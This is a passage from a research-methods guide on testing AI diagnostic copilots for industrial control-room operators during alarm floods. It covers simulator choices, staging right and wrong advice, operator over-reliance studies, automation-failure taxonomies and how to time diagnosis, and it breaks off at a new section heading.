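A microworld is a poor source of absolute error rates. Korean and American researchers compared Rancor with data from full-scope simulators and found that people made significantly more errors in Rancor, and that a larger share of those errors were wrong actions rather than omissions. A plant therefore should not use an error rate from a microworld in a safety case. The difference in error rates between two experimental arms may carry over better, but the researchers did not test this.

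Another Rancor study supports measuring performance instead of asking people which display they like. Staff at a reactor company viewed still images of four display styles and preferred Rancor's plain style, but they read three-dimensional graphics fastest and most accurately. Ulrich suggests that familiarity may explain their performance. Still images provide little evidence of how people would control a plant, but a team choosing by preference alone would not have picked the style that staff read best.

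Simple simulators can also fail for mundane reasons, such as inadequate alarms. In 2019 the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, obtained a free basic principles simulator of a small modular reactor from the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator* (Blackett, 2023) describes how the researchers set up three copies and tested two former operators, each running all three reactors alone. The simulator had 16 alarm tiles and no sound, so the team had to write an additional alarm display, which someone operated by hand from another computer during the trials.

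Introducing a fault was just as awkward because the simulator had no instructor station. The experimenter had to either schedule the fault in advance or enter it at the operator's workstation while the operator watched. The simulator also kept no log and could not start from a saved plant state. The researchers judged the room layout and displays good enough for further studies, but concluded that the alarms and scenario controls needed extensive redesign. The agency had built the simulator for teaching, and Blackett does not blame the agency for these gaps.

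An afternoon's trial would reveal most such problems. The experimenter should start from a saved state, introduce a fault out of the participant's sight, trigger a dozen alarms within a few minutes, and export a timestamped log of every alarm and operator action. Before recruiting anyone, the team needs to know how much programming it would take to fix any step that fails.

### PER4Mance

PER4Mance is the closest thing to a ready-made tool for alarm-flood experiments. Ung, Nemer and colleagues (2022) describe it in *PER4Mance Prototyping environment for research on human-machine interactions for alarm floods management*. They built it on the Tennessee Eastman process, the standard chemical-plant benchmark. The simulated plant uses a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper to turn four gases into two liquid products, and the operator has to keep the product ratio and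 production rate on target. The operator can change 12 inputs, and the simulation has 41 measured variables and 20 preset faults, such as the loss of one of the feeds.

The benchmark had no alarms because software under test does not need them. Ung and colleagues took high and low limits for the variables from a published dataset and programmed an alarm to appear whenever a variable crosses its limit. The simulated physics therefore produces the alarm flood, and the experimenter does not have to script each alarm. The alarms are also consistent with one another, so an operator can use them as real evidence when reasoning from causes to effects.

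The operator uses two screens. The first gives an overview, with production rate, product quality and hourly cost along the top, the main equipment in the middle and an alarm table to the right. Each line of the table shows an alarm's code, time, description and unit, and has a box to tick once the operator has acknowledged it. The second screen has a tab for each part of the plant, where the operator can open or close a valve directly or change an automatic controller's target. The displays follow an industry standard for control-room screens, with a grey background and red reserved for faults.

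In PER4Mance, a panel at the top right of the overview can display a diagnosis when a fault occurs. The experimenter sets it to show the right answer, a wrong one or none, which are three of the arms that a copilot trial needs. The panel works without an AI, so every participant in an arm can receive the same advice. Ung later used PER4Mance for two experiments with 20 participants each.

The environment's underlying simulation finishes in less than a minute at its normal speed, so the developers had to slow it down for people to use it. The speed setting also determines how much time pressure the operator feels. Suppose that a fault takes two hours to become dangerous in a real plant but 10 minutes in the simulator (invented numbers). An operator who needs six minutes to diagnose it would use 60% of the available time in the simulator but 5% in the plant. Such a test can compare experimental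 arms, but it cannot show whether operators would respond in time in a real plant.

PER4Mance is also designed for one operator, and a team that wanted to use it with several would have to program the changes itself. The standard recommends four levels of display, but the developers built only the top two, so an operator has no detailed page for a single piece of equipment. They admit that the graphics look dated and that the editing tool slows down as the screens fill up. Their paper does not describe a log of operator actions, so an experimenter should plan to add and test one.

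The files are free to download, but they run in MATLAB and Simulink, which are commercial products. Ung and colleagues call the environment open source without naming a licence, so a company should confirm the terms before building on it. MDS-Rely's *Tennessee Eastman Process simulator* is another starting point. It simulates the same process in Python and has a web dashboard where users can introduce disturbances. A team using it would probably have to build its own diagnosis panel.

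### The formaldehyde plant and its public data

The formaldehyde-plant simulator from the Polytechnic University of Turin has a busier task. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a plant that makes about 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour. It has six sections and 80 alarms at three priority levels, including some irrelevant alarms that the operator has to recognise and ignore. Every alarm has a written procedure. The participant works across three screens and, in one version, receives recommendations from an AI.

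The data are public on Zenodo, a research repository. They cover 92 participants in four groups, each of whom ran three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. The logs record which alarms were active, when the participant acknowledged them, which procedure was open and for how long, which part of the plant was on screen, and whether the participant adopted each recommendation. The dataset also includes questionnaires, eye-tracking recordings and measurements from a health-monitoring watch. Amazu and colleagues do not mention releasing the simulator itself, so a team that wants to run it would have to ask them.

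Even without the simulator, experimenters can use the dataset to estimate how much people vary and how strongly one person's results correlate across scenarios. Both numbers go into the sample-size formulas, and planners often have to guess them. A team can also write its whole analysis and run it on these data before its first participant arrives.

The dataset has weaknesses that affect such uses. Most participants were chemical-engineering students. The first 20 have no eye-tracking data, and some questionnaires are incomplete. The researchers asked most groups about situation awareness at set times, but asked the AI group right after particular actions, so a difference in answers between the AI group and the others could come from the timing.

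### OperAItor

Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London released OperAItor in 2026. It simulates an imaginary plant that makes acetone in a reactor and a distillation column, and it includes working AI agents. The simulator has 22 alarms, 11 protective interlocks and 20 test scenarios with one to three faults each. The agents detect a departure from normal operation, rank possible causes, look up the equipment involved and propose up to three commands. OperAItor also has a live operator console and installers for Windows, macOS and Linux. The code is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

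*OperAItor* evaluated AI agents in 500 test runs with no human operators. The only "operator" was a script that reset interlocks after the faults had ended. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest comparing people and agents on the same scenarios, provided both have the same information and the same time.

Matching the timing will take some work, because the simulated plant was paused while the agents decided. In one scenario a pump fails and, if nobody acts, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later. The slowest setup tested, which used a small language model and simulated each proposal before accepting it, took 405 seconds per decision on average. Had the plant kept running, that would have left about nine seconds to detect the fault, read the advice and act. The fastest setup took about eight seconds per decision. An experiment with people should use the software's mode in which the plant keeps running.

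OperAItor has two advantages for a human experiment. First, Vyas and Mercangöz publish how long the plant runs in each scenario without intervention, which gives the experimenter a time limit based on the plant's behavior. The plant stops between about seven minutes and more than three hours after the first fault, except in two scenarios where it never stops. Second, they publish a record of every run, including the exchanges with the language models, which supplies realistic mistakes to show to operators. In one run, liquid was leaking from a drum and the agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without an agent.

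The simulator has only 22 alarms, enough to pass the threshold for an alarm flood but too few to reproduce a severe one, which has hundreds. The code is open, so a team could add more.

### Open tools for cockpits, air traffic and power grids

OpenMATB is a free version of a test battery that NASA developed to study how people divide their attention in a cockpit. It uses CeCILL, a French free-software licence. The participant watches gauges, keeps a moving target centred with a joystick, responds to radio messages and pumps fuel between tanks. An experimenter schedules the events in a text file, and the program saves a timed log. OpenMATB can show whether reading an AI copilot's advice makes people neglect the joystick. It cannot test diagnosis in any depth, because a fault in one task does not spread to the others as it would in an aircraft.

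A team that needs a flyable aircraft can use FlightGear, a flight simulator released under the GNU General Public License. It can record flight variables to a file, but the team would have to build the failures, crew alerts and copilot's display itself.

BlueSky, from Delft University of Technology, simulates air traffic. Experimenters can write scenarios as timed commands, choose which variables to log and add Python modules, so they can script advice about which aircraft should turn or climb. Its display is much simpler than a controller's workstation, and professional controllers may therefore find the advice more useful in the simulator than they would at work.

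Grid2Op is a power grid simulator that the French transmission operator RTE created for training and comparing AI agents. It is licensed under the Mozilla Public License 2.0. The simulation moves forward in steps and pauses for a decision at each one, so a person using it is under no time pressure unless the experimenter adds a clock. Grid2Op suits the arm in which the AI works alone, but an arm with operators would also need a control-room display.

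AutoCAMS is closer in structure to a copilot trial than any of these. It simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. The operator has to keep oxygen, pressure and other variables within limits and repair faults. An automated aid proposes a diagnosis, which the experimenter can make wrong. Psychologists have used AutoCAMS to study over-reliance, and a new team may have to ask them for a copy and permission to change it.

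Any of these projects could stop being maintained during a year-long study. Before choosing one, a team should check the date of its last release and run the software on the computers the study will use. The team should then keep a copy of that exact version until the last participant has finished.

### Full-scope simulators

A plant's own training simulator is the obvious full-scope simulator for testing its copilot, because it has the right displays, procedures and physics, and the operators already know it. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks for nuclear plants. Training simulators copy one control room exactly, so they are hard to reconfigure for new equipment, and they are heavily used. A 1992 survey found that plants used them for an average of 2,000 hours a year, or about 38 hours a week.

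An experimenter could get around the shortage of hours by adding trials to training that is already scheduled. The NRC collects data on human error this way, and Gideon and Boring compare its method with a Korean one. In the NRC's programme, the plants' own trainers rate the operators' performance, which fits into normal training but produces some inconsistent judgements. In the Korean programme, specialist analysts review videos, logs and procedures, which is more consistent but takes much more labour. That labour is manageable for a copilot trial whose result depends on a few dozen diagnoses.

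Research facilities offer more freedom. The Human Systems Simulation Laboratory at Idaho National Laboratory has 15 large touchscreen panels that can display the control boards of different nuclear plants, and staff can rearrange the panels to match each control room. Hall and colleagues list models of four American plants, including Brunswick and Shearon Harris. The laboratory has an observation gallery and permanent support staff, and its work with power companies gives it access to qualified operators. Researchers can also change a display between sessions, which is useful in a copilot trial because crews can see today's boards in one arm and the improved boards in another.

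Halden's laboratory, HAMMLAB, dates from 1983 and has three full-scope nuclear simulators. Licensed crews work in a control room while experimenters run the scenario from a separate gallery, so participants don't see them introduce a fault. After their experience with the free simulator, the researchers commissioned a full-scope one for small modular reactors. Blackett reports that it was installed in HAMMLAB in July 2022, set up for six reactors, and that licensed operators took part in a first small study a month later. Even a full-scope simulator can have the wrong interface for the operators a study is about. Hall and colleagues warn that Halden's displays may be more fully digital than those in American control rooms.

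Both facilities are nuclear. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi is setting up a simulated pipeline control room with a $722,000 federal grant that runs from 2025 to 2027 (TAMU-CC, 2025). TAMU-CC (2026) announced in February that Honeywell is providing an operator-training simulator with its Experion control system and that Evans Consoles is furnishing the 30-by-20-foot room. The university has since shown the laboratory to visitors at a workshop.

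The project's researchers plan to study interface design, alarm presentation and workload. BIC Magazine adds that the laboratory might also serve companies without a simulator of their own. A copilot trial would fit well with this work, particularly a trial of the products Honeywell sells for Experion. If the university tests one of them, it should secure the right to publish the results whatever they are, because Honeywell would be supplying both the simulator and the product.

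### Selection table

A team can use the table to rule out simulators that lack a feature its main outcome requires. For example, an experiment on diagnosis time needs faults that spread, a clock that keeps running and a log of the operator's actions.

| Simulator | Task | Realism | Alarms | Logging | Scripting the AI's output | Cost and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER4Mance | Diagnose faults in a chemical plant | Good physics; simple task for one operator | High and low limits from a published dataset | Plan to add a log of actions | Built in: right, wrong or none | Free files; needs MATLAB and Simulink |
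| Formaldehyde plant | Handle alarms and follow procedures | Whole process, with irrelevant alarms and full procedures | 80, at three priorities | Detailed, including advice adopted | Has a recommendation display; ask the developers about changing it | Data public; ask Turin for the simulator |
| Rancor | Run a simplified nuclear plant | Simplified physics; easy for students to learn | Check whether they can flood | Check before use | Needs programming | Cheap to run; ask Idaho National Laboratory |
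| OperAItor | Keep an acetone plant running | Detailed model of an imaginary plant | 22 | Detailed for AI agents; check for human actions | Open code; can reuse recorded advice | Free, Apache 2.0 |
| OpenMATB | Divide attention among cockpit-like tasks | Low; no spreading faults | Simple gauge warnings | Timed log of events and actions | Needs a new module | Free, CeCILL |
| BlueSky | Direct air traffic | Realistic traffic; simple display | Conflict warnings | Configurable | Needs a new module | Free, open source |
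| Grid2Op | Operate a power grid | Realistic power flows; no running clock | Experimenter must add them | Records each step | Possible in code; needs a display | Free, Mozilla Public License 2.0 |
| AutoCAMS | Diagnose life-support faults | Simplified system with spreading effects | Few | Records actions and checks | Built-in diagnostic aid | Ask the researchers who use it |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Operate a nuclear plant | Full-scope, with changeable panels | Those of the modelled plant | Agree measures with staff | With staff support | Expensive; by research agreement |
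| Halden (HAMMLAB) | Operate one or several reactors | Full-scope, with digital displays | Full plant systems | Agree measures with staff | With staff support | Expensive; by research agreement |
| Texas A&M–Corpus Christi | Operate a pipeline | Industrial control system in a lookalike room | Industrial alarm system | Ask as the laboratory develops | Ask as the laboratory develops | New; may open to outside companies |

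## Writing the alarm-flood scenario and staging right and wrong advice

Once a team has a simulator, it needs two coordinated scripts, one for what goes wrong in the plant and which alarms follow, and one for what the copilot tells the operator and when. If the right diagnosis arrives after the plant has shut down, or the wrong one contradicts an alarm that everyone has just read, the team will learn little from the trial about how operators use advice.

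### From one fault to a usable scenario

The experimenter should start from a fault whose cause is known for certain. That is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter inserts the fault, but there may be few suitable faults. Ung found that only two of the 20 faults that come with PER4Mance, the Montreal simulator, set off an alarm flood.

The next step is to run the fault with nobody at the controls and record the time of every alarm. The experimenter then traces each alarm back to the cause, noting which alarms point toward it and which point elsewhere, and writes the copilot's messages alongside. In this invented example, a cooling valve sticks half open and a reactor overheats:

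| Time from first alarm | In the plant | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute before | Cooling valve sticks; no alarm | None | None |
| 0:00 | High reactor temperature | None | None |
| 0:50 | Third alarm | Cooling valve 50%, excess feed 30%, dirty heat exchanger 20% | Excess feed 50%, cooling valve 30%, dirty heat exchanger 20% |
| 2:00 | Sixth alarm | Cooling valve 70%, excess feed 30% | Excess feed 70%, cooling valve 30% |
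| 4:00 | Twelfth alarm | Cooling valve 90% | Excess feed 90% |
| 8:00 | High pressure trips the reactor | Trial ends | Trial ends |

Both versions of the advice appear at the same moments with the same confidence figures, so only the content differs. The wrong diagnosis is plausible because excess feed could also overheat this reactor.

Operators' actions will change this timetable. If someone cuts the feed after two minutes, the reactor may cool enough that the twelfth alarm never sounds, and the message it triggers never appears. The experimenter should rerun the fault with the most likely operator responses, including the one the wrong advice encourages, and then decide whether to trigger messages by alarm count or by elapsed time.

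Operators must also be able to find the cause from the displays. In the example, the feed flow reads normal, which rules out excess feed, and the coolant flow stays low although the controller has called for more. The experimenter should list such readings and ask a few people who know the plant, but not the fault, to find the cause without advice. If they fail even with unlimited time, the displays don't contain the answer, and it would be unfair to blame an operator for following wrong advice.

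Repeating this check with new people and the real time limit gives a rough unaided success rate. A rate near the middle is most useful because it leaves room for right advice to raise it and wrong advice to lower it.

The experimenter then decides what ends the trial, which would usually be a correct action, a trip or the time limit, and writes down which answers count as correct. The standard should be equally strict for every fault. In Ung's second experiment, participants had to open a valve to resolve one fault, but for the other, a loss of feed, they only had to acknowledge the loss aloud or pause the plant. A participant whose copilot had just named the lost feed could therefore pass by repeating the message.

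A pilot test with three or four people who will not take part in the main experiment shows whether the scripts work. The experimenter should check whether these people notice the messages, believe the AI produced them, and reach the later ones before the scenario ends. The scripts should not change after the pilot test.

### Causes that the alarms reveal and causes they hide

A trial needs both easy and difficult alarm floods. In an easy flood, an early alarm identifies the cause, so correct advice from the copilot adds little. Wrong advice contradicts evidence already on the screen, which lets experimenters see whether operators still look at that evidence. In a difficult flood, operators have little to check the advice against, so experimenters can see how much the copilot can help or harm them. A supplier who tested only difficult floods with correct advice would overstate the tool's everyday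 value.

Ung's two faults differ in how directly the alarms identify the cause. In Fault 6, the plant loses its supply of feed A, and the first alarm reports low flow of feed A. In Fault 1, the ratio between feeds A and C changes. The disturbance spreads through concentrations, temperatures and pressures, and the alarms come from those variables. The remedy is to open the valve for feed A by hand.

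Participants in the first experiment rated their workload significantly higher during Fault 1 than during Fault 6, but the number of alarms does not explain the difference. Fault 1 produced 15 alarms over 487 seconds and Fault 6 produced 27 over 912 seconds, so both averaged about 18 per 10 minutes. Both floods are mild compared with the severe ones operators can face. To study the effect of alarm volume separately, an experimenter could give two groups of participants the same fault and add irrelevant alarms for one group.

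### A working AI or a staged one

The experimenter can connect a working AI to the simulator or stage the AI's output. In the *Wizard-of-Oz method*, a hidden experimenter or a script produces output that participants believe comes from an AI. Ung's team used pre-programmed messages because training an algorithm to recognise the faults would have taken too much time and money.

The main advantage of staging the advice is control over errors. A hypothetical working copilot that is right 95% of the time would make about three errors in 60 runs, and experimenters couldn't choose which faults it got wrong or when. A script gives every participant the same error at the same point in the flood. It also lets a team test whether a diagnosis panel is worth having before building the AI behind it.

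Ung acknowledges that the staged AI tool did not process data, react to participants or adapt to changing conditions. This limitation matters more for copilots built on language models, because an operator who doubts a diagnosis can ask for the reasons. The model might then retract the error or defend it convincingly. A fixed script cannot reproduce either response, and a hidden person typing answers would vary in speed and wording each time.

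Invented errors may also be unlike real ones, and whether operators reject them will depend on how convincing the experimenter makes them. A good compromise is to run the working AI on the scenario many times, pick out mistakes it made, and replay them in the trials with wrong advice. The team could then run a smaller trial with the live system to see how operators question it.

Staged and replayed advice both deceive participants who believe a live AI is advising them. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only when the study's value justifies it and no effective honest alternative exists. It also requires researchers to explain the deception as early as feasible and let participants withdraw their data. Experimenters can reduce the deception by telling participants beforehand that the advice may be wrong and that the team controls parts of the simulation.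 Ung warned participants in the second experiment that the AI could make mistakes, and the university's ethics committee approved the study.

If the participants are working operators, their employer should not see individual results, because an error the experiment was designed to provoke could end up in a personnel file. The debriefing should also explain the true cause and remedy for each fault. Otherwise, an operator may return to the control room having learned to mistake a stuck cooling valve for excess feed.

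### The first Montreal experiment: right advice

Ung put 20 chemical-engineering students through both floods, one with the diagnostic tool on and one with it off. Five students took each of the four possible sequences, which balanced the order of the faults and of the tool. Most had watched a training video two days earlier that gave examples of four faults, including the two in the test, so some may have recognised a fault instead of diagnosing it.

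When the tool was on, it showed a first diagnosis after three alarms and changed the message after six, nine and twelve. If a message listed two or three possible causes, their confidence percentages added up to 100, but a single cause was shown with 90% confidence. Pressing a button beside a cause highlighted the related alarms.

With the tool off, the same panel showed "Fault found: Unknown" throughout the run. The experiment therefore compared right advice with no answer, and had no true unaided baseline.

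Ung paused each run three times to ask six questions about the state of the plant, collected a workload rating at the end and tracked the students' eyes, but did not score or time their diagnoses. The evidence that the tool helped is that situation awareness was higher with it on (F = 6.32; with this many people, about 4.38 is significant at the 5% level). Average awareness was above 80% in every condition.

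Students with the tool were better at predicting what the plant would do next during Fault 1, but there was no measurable difference during Fault 6. Ung concludes that the tool helps when the alarms are ambiguous and not when they are clear, which is plausible but goes further than the data. Each comparison within a fault is between two groups of 10 students, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. A direct test found no significant difference in the tool's effect between the two faults, either for overall awareness or for prediction.

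Other results need correcting or checking:

- Ung's abstract reports that the tool reduced workload, but the analysis found no significant effect of the tool on workload.
- Ung reports a significant overall effect on prediction with F = 4.00, which is below the threshold. The prediction score also rests on a single question at each pause.
- After students had acted on Fault 1, awareness was 73.33% with the tool and 88.33% without it, yet Ung describes this as an improvement. If all the students answered all six questions, the scores correspond to 44 and 53 correct answers out of 60. Either the labels are reversed or the tool made awareness worse at that point.

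An older experiment is another reason not to treat better awareness as better diagnosis. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested a tool that forecast critical alarms in a simulated chemical plant. According to Ung's summary, the forecasts supported diagnosis but did not help people identify the root cause more accurately.

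The eye-tracking results can also be interpreted in two ways. In the 25 of 40 recordings that were usable, students with the tool spent a smaller share of their time looking at the alarm table and a larger share looking at the plant's main performance figures. Ung counts this as a benefit because the alarm table can overwhelm people. But someone who reads fewer alarms is less likely to notice when a diagnosis doesn't fit the alarms.

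### The second Montreal experiment: wrong advice

The second experiment tested that danger. Again, 20 chemical-engineering students worked through both alarm floods, but this time the tool gave a right diagnosis in one and a wrong diagnosis in the other. The alarms and process readings were the same in both conditions, and a student could have found the true cause from them. The tool named a cause but left the student to work out the remedy.

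| Measure | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to act, Fault 1 | 64.3 seconds | 141.4 seconds |
| Average time to act, Fault 6 | 67.9 seconds | 173.8 seconds |
| Students who took the right action | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average workload, out of 100 | 63.8 | 68.2 (not significantly different) |
| Situation awareness | Higher | Lower |
| Trust in the tool | Higher | Lower |

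Students given wrong advice took more than twice as long to act, and Ung reports that 17 of the 20 (85%) followed the incorrect diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 62% to 97%, and even the lower end would worry anyone planning to install such a tool.

Ung charts the number of correct actions but does not state it in the text. The reported odds ratio of 6.93 implies that 11 students acted correctly with right advice, since (11 ÷ 9) ÷ (3 ÷ 17) = 6.93. The other nine failed even though the tool had given them the correct cause, so the 85% failure rate with wrong advice does not prove that all of those who failed had followed the tool. Some of the 17 may have rejected the wrong diagnosis and then chosen the wrong remedy anyway. The experiment also had no unaided arm, so it cannot show how many students would have failed alone.

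Over-reliance remains the most likely explanation for much of the difference, especially since most students who received wrong advice on the easy fault, Fault 6, failed. Ten students received wrong advice on each of the two faults and only three of the 20 succeeded, so at least seven failed on Fault 6, even though its first alarm revealed the cause by reporting the lost feed.

The statistical test treated the 40 runs as coming from 40 different people, although each student did two. A test that pairs each student's runs would give a p-value between 0.008 and 0.057, depending on how many students succeeded in both. The harm is probably real, but this experiment alone does not give a precise estimate of its size.

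Situation awareness was the same in both conditions before the fault, as it should have been. It was lower with wrong advice both during the flood and after the student had acted. Trust was also lower (F = 5.52). The drop in students' stated intention to rely on the tool was just short of significant (F = 4.28), though Ung reports it as significant.

Students reported trusting the tool less but followed it anyway, which Ung sees as a disconnect. But they rated their trust at the end of each run, so they may instead have believed the tool when they acted and lost trust only when the plant failed to recover. To find out whether people follow a copilot they distrust, an experimenter has to measure their trust before they act.

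Both samples were small groups of students, and Ung suggests that novices tend to default to the AI's guidance. A useful replication would keep the same staged messages, recruit working operators, use faults they hadn't seen in training, and add runs without the diagnosis panel. It would also record the stated diagnosis separately from the remedy, so the analyst could distinguish a participant who believed the tool from one who didn't know which valve to open.

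### Ways for a copilot to fail

A wrong diagnosis is only one of the failures that a trial might stage. Silence, lateness and advice that hides the fault put different demands on the operator:

| Failure | How to stage it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The panel reports no diagnosis throughout | Time lost waiting for an answer |
| Wrong diagnosis | A plausible cause that the displays contradict | Whether the operator checks it |
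| Late diagnosis | The right cause appears after most operators have settled on a theory | Whether they change their minds |
| Hidden fault | The advice removes the symptoms but leaves the cause | Whether anyone keeps looking |

Hidden faults are the hardest to write, and Ung describes a good example to follow. Skjerve and colleagues simulated a pressurised water reactor in which a valve failed and a small leak began in the letdown system, which helps to regulate pressure. An automatic controller compensated, so the crew could not detect the leak from the pressure. A second leak followed nearby, and the automation turned on charging pumps to hold the pressure steady. Every automatic action followed the system's rules, but the crew then had to distinguish two leaks with similar symptoms and no direct indication of either.

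A copilot could create the same problem by, for example, repeatedly recommending adding coolant to a leaking circuit, which would work for a few minutes each time. To stage this failure, the experimenter has to let the plant respond realistically to each action instead of relying on a fixed list of messages.

The reactor example also raises the question of what counts as an automation failure. On a narrow definition, automation fails only when it malfunctions. On a broad one, it also fails when it works as designed but leaves the operator unable to see or control what is happening. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argue that definitions that are too narrow or too broad limit what models of human performance can explain. They use three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow view, and sort the problems into three main groups:

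- In an *elementary automation failure*, a particular automatic function stops working or works badly, as when an instrument loses power.
- In a *systemic automation failure*, the trouble comes from the way equipment, functions and automated logic interact, as when a controller compensates for a leak and conceals it.
- In a *human-automation interaction breakdown*, the automation keeps working, but its design does not suit the people using it, as when it changes mode without making this clear.

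The boundaries are hard to apply to a copilot. Ung classifies the silent tool as an elementary failure and the wrong diagnosis as a systemic one, because the wrong diagnosis comes from faulty reasoning across several automated processes. But one could equally call a wrong diagnosis elementary, since a single function gave a bad output while the rest of the plant's automation kept working. A late diagnosis could be elementary if a server is slow, or an interaction breakdown if the designers chose to wait for more alarms than an operator has time for.

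*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) divides the subject differently, into four classes based on how people and automation interact. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses on what the interface conveys, since pilots can be misinformed both when automation breaks and when it works as designed. This approach suits copilot trials well because an experimenter can vary the display while keeping the error the same. For example, one arm might show the wrong diagnosis alone, while another shows it beside the reading that contradicts it.

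Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that a taxonomy will directly prevent failures but thinks one could help find hazards during testing. That is enough to make a taxonomy useful to scenario writers, because experimenters without one tend to repeat the failures that are easiest to stage. When Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failure events from research on driving automation into Skraaning and Jamieson's three groups, they found only two studies that had used a systemic failure. A copilot team could list how its own product might fail in each group, then stage the failures that pose a serious hazard and have a realistic chance of happening.

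### First failures and frequent failures

A wrong diagnosis after weeks of good advice tests operators differently from one every few trials, because operators who see frequent errors learn to check the advice, while those who have seen none have little reason to. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), MITRE's review of research on complacency, quotes a US Aviation Safety Reporting System definition of complacency as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant.

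In a classic 1993 study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor automation in simulated flight tasks while also steering and managing fuel. People missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. The effect disappeared when monitoring was their only job. The automation failed repeatedly, so this was not a pure test of a first failure. But the results suggest that steady performance and a heavy workload together discourage checking, and an operator with a dependable copilot in an alarm flood faces both.

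The second Montreal experiment cannot show how people respond to wrong advice after a long run of good advice. Half the students received the wrong diagnosis in their first run, and the others had seen the tool give only one correct diagnosis before it. Their readiness to follow the wrong diagnosis is more striking because they had had little chance to build trust in the tool. Operators with months of good experience with the tool might follow a wrong diagnosis even more readily, or they might equally have learned which faults it handles badly.

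To stage the copilot's first failure, the experimenter could have participants spend a morning on routine work in which the copilot correctly diagnoses a dozen minor faults, each taking a few minutes. In the afternoon, the copilot would give a wrong diagnosis during an alarm flood. A second group would follow the same schedule but face that flood without the copilot, so that fatigue and practice affect both groups equally.

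Each operator can experience the copilot's first failure only once. If 12 of 20 operators follow the first wrong diagnosis and 5 of 20 follow the second (invented numbers), the average of about 43% describes neither situation. The analyst should report the two rates separately and give the first more weight if the installed copilot will rarely be wrong.

The circumstances in which errors occur also matter. Many experiments scatter failures at random, so participants cannot learn when to be careful. Real copilots are more likely to fail in particular circumstances, such as after a sensor has drifted or when two faults overlap. If experimenters place the scripted error in such a circumstance, and tell participants about it in training as real operators would be told, they can test whether participants recognise the danger.

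### Does more automation make failures worse?

The first-failure problem is part of a broader claim that the more automation does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation that is correct and helps to a standing tree, and automation that fails and does harm to a falling one. Ung tells a different version, in which a lumberjack who has switched to a chainsaw is out of practice with the axe when the chainsaw breaks down.

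The claim affects whether to build a copilot that ranks the alarms or one that names the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators using the ranking take the right action in 75% of floods when it works and 65% when it fails, while operators using the diagnosis do so in 90% and 40%, respectively. Which version a plant should prefer depends on how often each fails, and so on its break-even reliability.

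The best evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch and colleagues. More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but poorer situation awareness and performance after the automation failed. Few of the studies tested professional operators in realistic settings, so the pattern may not hold for people with years of training and well-rehearsed procedures.

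Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the trade-off among professional operators in a realistic process-control simulation and did not find it. They concluded that the lumberjack effect may not apply to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had also questioned whether existing data on human performance could support design decisions in such settings.

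Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was not a fair test. They objected to the kind of automation it used, its lack of a measure of routine performance and how it assessed awareness. They also thought it might have included too few people to detect the effect, and that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and remained sceptical.

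The objection about routine performance is serious, because detecting a trade-off requires measuring both sides of it. But the weakness of one experiment with professionals does not show that a meta-analysis of mostly simpler tasks applies to them. A team choosing between two versions of a copilot should treat the effect as a real possibility and test for it in its own plant. The test requires the same operators, or comparable groups, to use each version both when its advice is right and when it is wrong, with enough wrong-advice trials to reveal a large loss.

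## Measuring diagnosis time and diagnostic error

The scripts determine what operators see, but a trial's result also depends on when the experimenter starts the clock and which answers count as correct. These choices can make the same copilot look helpful or harmful, so they belong in the written plan with the time limit and the primary outcome.

### One timeline for each trial

All the events in a trial should carry times from the same clock, normally the simulator's. The times below are invented and continue the example of the cooling valve that sticks half open:

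| Event | Definition | How to record it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault onset | The simulator inserts the fault | Simulator log | 0:00 |
| First alarm | The fault triggers its first alarm | Alarm log | 1:00 |
| Detection | The operator first shows awareness of a problem | Speech, or opening a relevant display | 1:15 |
| Stated diagnosis | The operator commits to a cause | Spoken report or menu | 4:30 |
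| First corrective action | The operator first does something that addresses the cause | Action log | 5:10 |
| Recovery | The affected variables return to normal and stay there for a set period | Simulator log | 8:20 |

In the arms with AI, the experimenter also logs when each message appears.

Timing detection, diagnosis and action separately shows where a copilot saves time. If it shortens only the time from diagnosis to action, it is probably helping operators find the procedure, and better procedure displays might give the plant the same benefit. A shorter time from detection to diagnosis is evidence that the copilot's diagnosis helps.

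Detection is the hardest event to observe. Acknowledging an alarm takes one click and does not show that the operator has understood it. Adhitya and colleagues, who tested a tool that predicts alarms, instead checked whether, within 30 seconds of an alarm, participants opened the trend display for the variable that triggered it. In one scenario, 17 of the 30 participants without predictions did so, on average nine seconds after the alarm. The other 13 may have noticed the alarm and gone straight to another display. Because this measure gives no detection time for so many participants, it can help explain a result but is a poor primary outcome.

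An operator may also act before diagnosing the fault, for example by cutting the feed to buy time before knowing why the reactor is overheating. The analyst should record this as a containing action, because it does not address the cause and is weak evidence that the operator has found it.

### Advice that comes before the first alarm

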